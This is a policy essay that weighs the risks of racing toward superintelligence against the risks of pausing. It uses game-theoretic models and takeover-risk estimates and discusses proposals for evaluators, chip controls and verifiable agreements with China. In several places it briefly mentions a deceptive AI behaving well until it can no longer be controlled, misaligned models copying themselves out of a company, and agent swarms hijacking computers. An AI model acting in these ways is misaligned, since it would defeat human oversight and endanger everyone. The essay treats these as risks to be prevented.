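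In the simple model, *v* measures only how bad losing would be. In a race, a government's *beliefs* about *v* also affect how many risks it takes. A government that thinks a rival's victory would be as bad as extinction will take more risks, which raises *m*. If governments believe the authoritarian objection, undercaution is therefore more likely to end in takeover. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, quoted by Rendall and colleagues, fear that officials will revive the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and accept a double-digit risk of losing control. The belief that a short lead decides everything may have a similar effect. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead does more to determine who wins.

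Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, also assume that losing is bad but better than a shared disaster. In their model, if the country that is behind is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, it doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. If it is very hostile and fairly close to the leader, it cuts corners to gamble for the lead, and the shared risk *falls* if it catches up. China is fairly close behind. If it also proved very hostile, restraint that let it catch up might make AI takeover less likely and Chinese domination more likely.

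Katzke and Futerman consider a rival's decisive advantage just as bad as losing control of AI, so *v* is 0. In their example, America sees a 10 per cent chance that its own superintelligence would escape control, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America doesn't. A government that thinks both outcomes equally bad will prefer the 10 per cent risk and build. But if China would keep control of its AI, building is the better choice only when *v* is below 0.5. Above that, a 20 per cent chance of Chinese rule is a smaller expected loss than a 10 per cent chance of losing control.

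Once they include the risks of war and of dictatorship at home, they describe the situation as a *trust dilemma* and don't conclude that countries should race. In a trust dilemma, each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 each if both hold back and 1 each if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. (Their printed table seems to swap these last two, but the text makes the intended order clear.) On these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 11 per cent likely to do the same. The threshold is this low because racing alone is worth only a fifth as much as mutual restraint. If racing alone were worth 9, the country would need to be more than 50 per cent confident.

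In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) use the most flexible of these models to ask when a moratorium on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss is worth 1 − *W*, where *W* runs from 0, if losing does no harm, to 1, if the winner takes everything. An uncontrolled AI harms both sides by *C*, which can be greater than 1. In the model, a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of producing an uncontrolled AI, while one that pauses and still wins has none.

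For two evenly matched countries in a winner-takes-all race, with the lower of the two levels of technological uncertainty that Roussel and colleagues illustrate, their formulas imply that a joint pause is stable only if *C* is at least 1.6. A country would pause while its rival raced only if *C* were at least 8.9. These thresholds can be converted to the scale from takeover to a good future. If catastrophe is worth −1.6, losing 0 and winning 1, then losing is 61 per cent of the way from catastrophe to victory. So a joint pause needs *v* to be at least 0.61, and pausing alone needs it to be at least about 0.9. Between those values, each country will pause if it trusts the other to.

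Uneven races can turn out differently. Suppose one country is far enough ahead to win 82 per cent of the time when both act alike, and *C* is 3. The leader then does best to pause even though its rival races, which Roussel and colleagues call "subversion". Pausing halves the risk of catastrophe, from 15 to 7.5 per cent, but raises the chance of a safe victory for the rival from 15.5 to 42.5 per cent. This closely resembles what worries supporters of the authoritarian objection. The leader pauses only because a *C* of 3 makes *v* equal to 0.75. If *v* were below about 0.72, it would race.

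In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon also find, according to Tan, that mutual restraint is stable when the cost of misalignment exceeds the advantage of moving first. Tan concludes instead that the size of the catastrophe makes no difference, partly because the two models start at different points. Abraham and colleagues let countries choose whether to race at all, while Tan assumes they already expect their rivals to press on. Fear of takeover may therefore do more to prevent a race than to stop one that is already under way.

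In all of these models, a rival's victory is at worst as bad as the shared disaster. Armstrong and colleagues mention that it could be worse but set the possibility aside. People who fear a cruel and endless tyranny more than extinction would put *v* below 0, so even the models in which losing is worst understate these people's reasons to race.

### Is overcaution still reversible?

A temporary pause could result in a permanent dictatorship. If undercaution is considered the worse error because its effects are irreversible, the same reasoning applies to overcaution.

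Some of the asymmetry survives, because a government that holds back can usually change its mind. It can watch its rival's models, chips and data centres, and speed up again before it has lost its whole lead. A government that presses on can also stop, but it may not know when to, because a deceptive AI could behave well until it was too powerful to control. A rival that is catching up will probably leave plenty of evidence. Suppose this evidence lets the democracies recover 60 per cent of the times when restraint would otherwise end in the rival's permanent rule. In the second case, *q* then falls from 0.5 to 0.2 and the break-even rises from 38 to 60 per cent.

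This depends on the rival's progress being visible and fairly gradual. If China automated AI research in secret and then improved its AI very quickly, the democracies might not notice until they were years behind.

### Which loss is larger?

If a rival's permanent dictatorship would keep a fraction *v* of the value of a good future, a takeover is 1/(1 − *v*) times as bad as that dictatorship. If *v* is 0.2, a takeover is only 1.25 times as bad. For it to be ten times as bad, *v* would have to be 0.9.

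Some people would accept a figure that high. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton on the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He thought it better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. His view makes most sense for someone who puts great weight on survival itself or who expects slavery to end one day, and the second reason doesn't apply if the tyranny is permanent.

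For someone who shares Bostrom's concern for humanity's whole potential, a permanent dictatorship is almost as bad as takeover. If OscarD's comfortable dictatorship scores 2 out of 100 and takeover scores 0, the loss from takeover is only 1.02 times as large. People who care most about suffering may rank a cruel dictatorship below takeover. So, judging only by the size of the loss, the claim that undercaution is *much* worse holds only for people who think a permanent dictatorship would still be worth a great deal.

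### Which loss is more likely?

Published estimates indicate how much the risk of takeover could fall with more safety work. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, describes five plans that need progressively less political will. He puts the risk of takeover at 7 per cent under Plan A and 75 per cent under Plan E, where almost nobody makes a dedicated effort. A critique by Charbel Raphaël on the Alignment Forum lists 20 per cent for Plan C and 45 per cent for Plan D, in which a small team inside a company works on safety with limited computing power.

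These figures cover every level of difficulty, so differences between them correspond to the whole left side of the model, (1 − *p*)(*m* − *r*). Moving from Plan D to Plan C would reduce the risk by 25 percentage points. For someone who puts *p* at 50 per cent and *v* at 0, the move is worthwhile unless it raises the chance of a rival's permanent rule by more than 50 points in the worlds where alignment is easy. The comparison overstates the benefit of restraint, because the plans differ in effort and political support as well as speed. Roussel and colleagues use a total catastrophic risk of 15 per cent, based on surveys of AI researchers. If that is right, restraint can't reduce the risk by more than 15 points, and with the same *p* and *v* it is worthwhile only if *q* is below 30 per cent.

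No comparable estimates exist for *q*, but permanent world rule would require several more things to happen after the lead was lost. If a long pause by the democracies alone were certain to lose the lead, and one lost lead in ten ended in permanent world rule, *q* would be 0.1. With *v* at 0, the break-even would be 75 per cent if restraint cut the risk of takeover by 30 percentage points, but only 33 per cent if it cut the risk by 5. Both figures are somewhat too high, because the other nine in ten lost leads would also do harm, especially to countries without nuclear weapons.

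The smaller reduction is more realistic for a long pause that the rival ignores. After the first year or so, the rival would be doing the dangerous work itself, and more democratic caution would do little to prevent a takeover except through safety research that the rival chose to use. A pause short enough to keep the lead gives less time for safety work, but the democracies still build the first superintelligence and can apply what they have learned to it. Undercaution is therefore likely to remain the more probable route to a permanent loss if the pause is that short or the rival holds back too. If the democracies alone pause for many years, overcaution may well be the more probable route, unless alignment is very likely to be hard.

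## Which kinds of restraint guard against both errors?

Neither Amodei nor Lifland wants the democracies to pause for many years while China races. Their plans combine several kinds of restraint, which affect the risks of takeover and of losing the lead differently:

| Measure | Risk of AI takeover | Risk of losing the lead |
|---|---|---|
| Independent inspectors inside AI companies | Lower, if somebody acts on what they find | Hardly changes |
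| Better security against theft | Somewhat lower, because it also makes it harder for an AI to escape | Lower |
| A wait before using each new model for AI research | Lower | Slightly or moderately higher, depending on the wait |
| Tighter chip controls on China | Lower only if the democracies spend the extra lead on safety | Lower, though a deal may become harder |
| A short pause with an offer to China | Much lower if China accepts | Somewhat higher if China refuses |
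| A slowdown that both sides can verify | Much lower | Low, if each side can catch cheating quickly |
| A long pause by the democracies alone | Hardly changes if China races | Much higher |

### Amodei's three steps

By "pacing the frontier", Amodei doesn't mean a halt. He wants companies to take long enough to align and safeguard each model, and outsiders to confirm that they have done so. His September essay proposes three steps, not necessarily in this order:

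1. *Embedded evaluators.* Each company gives a team of outsiders roughly the access its own employees have. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products.
2. *Democratic coordination.* AI companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the pace of unchecked progress.
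3. *Global coordination.* Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and evaluators have since started work there. The idea comes from banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks listen to supervisors because the government can punish them severely. Evaluators invited by a company have no such power. Karpf also doubts that the industry can restrain itself against its own interests, and points out that Amodei's worries haven't led him to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing.

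The law that Amodei outlined in November would give evaluators more power. Every frontier company would have to admit them and to assess the risks each time it started training a frontier model or using one internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models, and the government could block a release, or even a training run, that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

Amodei also wants to require companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve later ones, because he fears that AI systems may soon build their own successors without any human involvement or understanding. A government agency could lengthen the wait. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei would leave states free to pass stricter safety laws in most areas, and companies that obeyed the federal law would still be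 liable for harm they caused through carelessness.

A law would help get all major developers to slow down, which voluntary coordination may not achieve. *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) notes that the industry hasn't agreed on what counts as pacing, which could mean limiting what models can do or how much computing power goes into developing new ones. Competition law may also stop rival companies from agreeing to slow down. Leicht thinks that if even one major developer refused to join, the world would face almost as much risk as before.

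Anthropic has delayed its next round of pretraining by six weeks and is trying a 14-day wait. Together, these delays should reduce its lead only slightly. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it has better filters against misuse. The pause may also help preserve the lead, since Chinese laboratories can't distil a model they can't access. But it does little to prevent takeover, because a misaligned model could escape from the company before it is released.

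### Where would the time come from?

Amodei thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own. Studying them to solve alignment would have been like experimenting on bacteria to understand human psychology. Researchers can learn far more from today's models, and the danger is closer. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned agents could take over the entire internet by hijacking computers.

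This is a good argument for slowing down now, but there is also some reason to keep part of the lead for later, because a month of research may be even more useful when the models are closer to the ones that could take over.

Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, but he thinks democracies can usually use up only 6 to 12 months of their lead. Gaining the full amount would require either a longer lead or China's agreement.

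To lengthen the lead over China, Amodei asked Washington not to sell it powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to chips in other countries (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). He believes these measures would widen the lead significantly over the next three to five years. Mowshowitz lists three bills in Congress that he supports for this purpose.

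If the American lead is nine months, the middle of Amodei's range, and the new rule on remote access adds about three months, as the rough estimate for Moonshot suggested, the lead would be about a year. That is the least he hopes for and leaves no margin. In Anthropic's more optimistic scenario for 2028, the lead grows to between 12 and 24 months, which would be enough, but only if the controls worked very well.

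A very long lead might also provoke the conflict it was supposed to prevent, perhaps over Taiwan. Bauschard points out that even if Americans see the lead as a safety margin, China could conclude that this is its last chance to act.

### Pause first, or agree first?

Lifland thinks that even two years wouldn't be enough for researchers to learn, with high confidence, how to align a superintelligence, including if AI speeds up their work. No realistic American lead would last the many years he thinks they need, so he wants an agreement with China. He thinks America should pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, America would resume as slowly as it could without losing, while also trying to slow China down.

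Amodei called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable" in November. He cited his fear that authoritarian states would build AI first, the technology's great benefits, and his belief that people could build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed that. *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition* (Betz, 2026) reports that, a week later, he said he would support a pause if it was global, included China and could be verified.

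So Amodei and Lifland might both accept the same agreement. Lifland would pause to get it, while Amodei would pause only once China had agreed.

Lifland and Amodei's most important factual disagreement is about how long alignment will take. If it takes a year or two, chip controls might provide enough time without an agreement. If it takes ten years, no likely lead is long enough, so only an agreement could provide the time. Lifland reads Amodei as believing that America could make the risk very small by slowing down at home, though he admits that Amodei doesn't say so explicitly.

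Some of the earlier illustrative figures show what Lifland's offer would have to achieve. If alignment has an even chance of being easy, and a takeover and a rival's permanent rule are equally bad, the chance of either outcome is 20 per cent when both sides race, 7.5 per cent when both hold back, and 42.5 per cent when only the democracies hold back. The earlier threshold of 64 per cent is based on these figures and applies to a democracy that can't change its mind.

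A democracy that pauses briefly and resumes if China refuses takes a much smaller gamble. If a failed offer adds two percentage points to the 20 per cent risk, the offer is worth making as long as China is at least 14 per cent likely to accept. If failure adds five points, China must be at least 29 per cent likely to accept.

But America could also offer a deal without pausing first, as Amodei would prefer. Suppose that offer had a 20 per cent chance of success. Assuming the smaller loss from failure, pausing first would be better only if it impressed Beijing enough to raise that chance to at least 31 per cent.

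Giving up months of America's lead might impress Beijing a good deal, because a government that cared only about winning would be unlikely to do it. But the testimony of Sakharov and Alibek suggests that a rival might suspect a trick, so China would want proof that American laboratories had really stopped. Embedded evaluators could help provide that proof if China trusted them, so Amodei's first step would be useful to Lifland too.

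China could also agree to the talks and drag them out while its laboratories caught up. If America kept hoping for a deal, its short pause could become the long, one-sided pause that Lifland wants to avoid. A deadline would reduce this danger, as long as China believed America would keep to it.

### Washington's answer

The day after Amodei's first essay appeared, President Trump opposed slowing AI development. Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that he wanted to keep America's lead over China because "whoever wins AI wins". He said winning would also help deal with the risks. He accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" who were "bringing up things that won't happen".

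If those things won't happen, any slowdown for safety is overcaution, and Trump's conclusion follows. But Elon Musk and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had publicly agreed with Amodei, and both have strong commercial reasons not to slow down, so it's hard to dismiss all the warnings as the work of people who want America to lose.

The claim that winning helps with the risks is partly true. A lead protects America against hostile uses of Chinese AI and gives American companies time for safety work. But they can still lose control of their own systems if they don't use that time. Trump's slogan also equates a delay of days with one of years. Leavy, who called Amodei's plan a gift to China, thought Trump's instinct was right.

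Amodei shares much of this view. In a passage that Bauschard quotes, he agrees with Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that a Chinese lead would be a grave danger. He expects Chinese projects either to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to avoid or, if they get through safely, to be able to dominate the democracies militarily. He disagrees with Trump about how much of its lead America can safely give up.

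The administration has been more willing to accept inspection than delay. Later in September, Trump and several AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which, according to Amodei, encouraged steps similar to embedded evaluators. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Inspection takes very little of the companies' time, so even a government determined to win has no good reason to refuse it. But the accord's commitments are voluntary, so Karpf's objection still applies.

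### Beijing's answer

*China hits back at Anthropic CEO's AI slowdown call* (The News International, 2026) reports that China's foreign ministry quickly dismissed Amodei's warning as fearmongering. The commerce ministry took his essay as proof that America wanted "technological hegemony in AI". Stan remarks that the commerce ministry was treating one chief executive's blog post as if it were White House policy.

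*Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), published by the state-run newspaper Global Times, quotes several Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms and technology analyst, thought it contradictory to admit that pacing needs Chinese cooperation while trying to slow China down and widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University suspected that Amodei wanted to protect his company from cheaper Chinese models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who had worked with Amodei, said that describing AI as decisive for national security makes an AI company look like "strategic infrastructure" and raises its value.

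Chip controls give America time to be careful, but as Xiang recognises, they also make its offer of cooperation look like a way to keep China behind. The difficulty is real even though a newspaper controlled by the Chinese state was unlikely to publish a defence of Amodei, and Chinese companies have commercial interests too.

A country can agree to limit AI with a rival while still restricting exports to it. America and the Soviet Union agreed to limit nuclear missiles in 1972, while Western countries still restricted exports of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc. An AI agreement would be harder to keep separate from trade, because it would probably limit the use of the same chips that America refuses to sell.

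Easier access to chips is an obvious thing to offer China in return. Letting Chinese companies rent chips in inspected data centres outside China would be safer than selling them chips, which America couldn't get back if the deal collapsed. America and its partners could cut off access to the rented chips if China cheated. Renting would partly reverse the November rule on remote access and shorten the American lead, so it makes sense only as part of a deal that limits what the chips may be used for.

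Leicht and Singer report that Beijing rejected both the controls and the idea of slowing down. Singer thinks this position reflects present tensions and may change as Chinese companies see signs of catastrophic risk in their own models. The Chinese regulator's September warning about loss of control was already a small sign of change. Another came that month during Xi Jinping's visit to the White House, when the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents.

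A hotline could stop one side from mistaking a runaway AI for a deliberate cyberattack. It could also give each government evidence that the danger is real. But each side decides what to report. The Soviet government already had a hotline to Washington when anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979, and it still blamed the deaths on tainted meat.

### What would an agreement have to check?

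*AI 2040: Plan A* sets out what the AI Futures Project would like an international deal to achieve. The group's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when AI above a specified level of capability appears, either in one country or internationally. In *AI 2040*, governments agree on pacing before America adopts serious rules at home. The group now says that it may be better to start at home, which would at least let governments test inspection methods before they have to rely on them abroad.

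Satellites can't show how capable a model is, so inspectors would have to begin with things they can count, chiefly chips. Records of chip sales would help them work out how many were missing. Counts would be less reliable for chips smuggled into China or made by Chinese companies.

They would then have to find out what the chips were doing, which is hard to tell from outside the building. A waiting period would be harder to check, because a company could follow the rules on training while secretly using its latest model for research. Somebody would need to see its internal records or talk to its staff. Embedded evaluators could do this in America, and a treaty might require something similar in China, though the Chinese government would have to let the evaluators report what they found.

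It isn't yet clear how far any of this can work. Singer calls the science of verification "nascent" and says nobody yet knows what is technically possible. Nearly 1,400 employees of leading AI companies have signed a statement calling for tools to pace automated AI research. If governments wait to fund those tools until they want an agreement, the tools may not be ready in time.

The type of limit also matters. Amodei would block models that reach certain levels of capability unless their safety and security have improved to match. Lifland prefers to cap the computing power that companies may use for AI research. He supports giving the government power to block dangerous models, but thinks its decisions will be open to dispute because the science of risk assessment is still so poor. This seems a strong argument for a cap between rivals, since American and Chinese inspectors might never agree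 that a model was safe but could agree on how many chips a laboratory was using.

Verification can also conflict with security. Inspectors with access to a laboratory's models, records and internal messages could learn its best methods or help someone steal a model. They might be able to check measurements of chip use without seeing the model's weights, but researchers still have to make this reliable.

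The Toda Peace Institute wants the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next leap in AI. Its proposal would draw on arms-control methods designed for periods of low trust, and give power over the most dangerous systems to a body that no single coalition controls. China would find it harder to dismiss such a body as an American attempt at containment. But a process open to every country could take years, even though only a few countries can build leading models. America and China could agree on inspections first and invite others to join later.

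### How fast would inspectors have to be?

No inspection system would catch everything, but it wouldn't have to for America to stay ahead. Suppose America is *L* months ahead when both sides stop, and China secretly carries on. The secret project runs at a fraction *c* of full speed. America takes *a* months to discover it, then *b* months to restart its own work while China goes at full speed. China gains *c* × *a* + *b* months, and America stays ahead if that is less than *L*.

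With a six-month lead and one month needed to restart, America could take almost five months to discover a project running at full speed without losing its lead. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times as much compute makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which suggests that a project with a tenth of the usual compute might run at about 30 per cent of full speed. America would then have about 16 months to find it. Inspectors should therefore look for large projects first.

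These times would be much shorter if the secret project could automate its own research, since it might make years of progress in a few months. A joint slowdown is easier to enforce if it starts well before AI can automate that research.

China would need stricter inspections of America than America would need of China, because China starts behind and American cheating would immediately put it further behind. If Americans want intrusive inspections in China, Beijing would probably ask for even more intrusive ones in California, which American companies may find hard to accept.

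### Keeping the option to resume

Restraint that depends on a rival's behaviour is useful only if the democracies can resume development quickly. A government can easily lift a waiting period, but a full pause is harder to reverse if research teams have broken up or companies have stopped building data centres. America could keep building data centres during a pause so that it could catch up quickly if China broke the agreement.

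Building new data centres during a pause would make the pause safer but less convincing, because Beijing might see them as preparation for a sprint. If the pause ended, the extra computing power could also produce a sudden jump in capability, just when safety researchers most needed gradual progress. Letting inspectors see the data centres would help ease Beijing's suspicions but wouldn't prevent the jump.

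Resuming also takes political will. Signs of Chinese progress may be ambiguous, and a government that has told voters AI is too dangerous to build may hesitate to start again. Companies losing money during the pause might exaggerate China's progress to end it sooner. A government could reduce both problems by deciding beforehand what evidence would justify resuming, and by having its own analysts, rather than the companies, judge that evidence.

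None of this would help if China had stolen America's best model just before the pause. *L* would then be close to zero, and China could get ahead before inspectors noticed anything. Better security, which most AI companies still need, would protect the lead and make it harder for a misaligned AI to copy itself out of the company, so it's worth having even without a pause. A government that wants to pause should improve security first.
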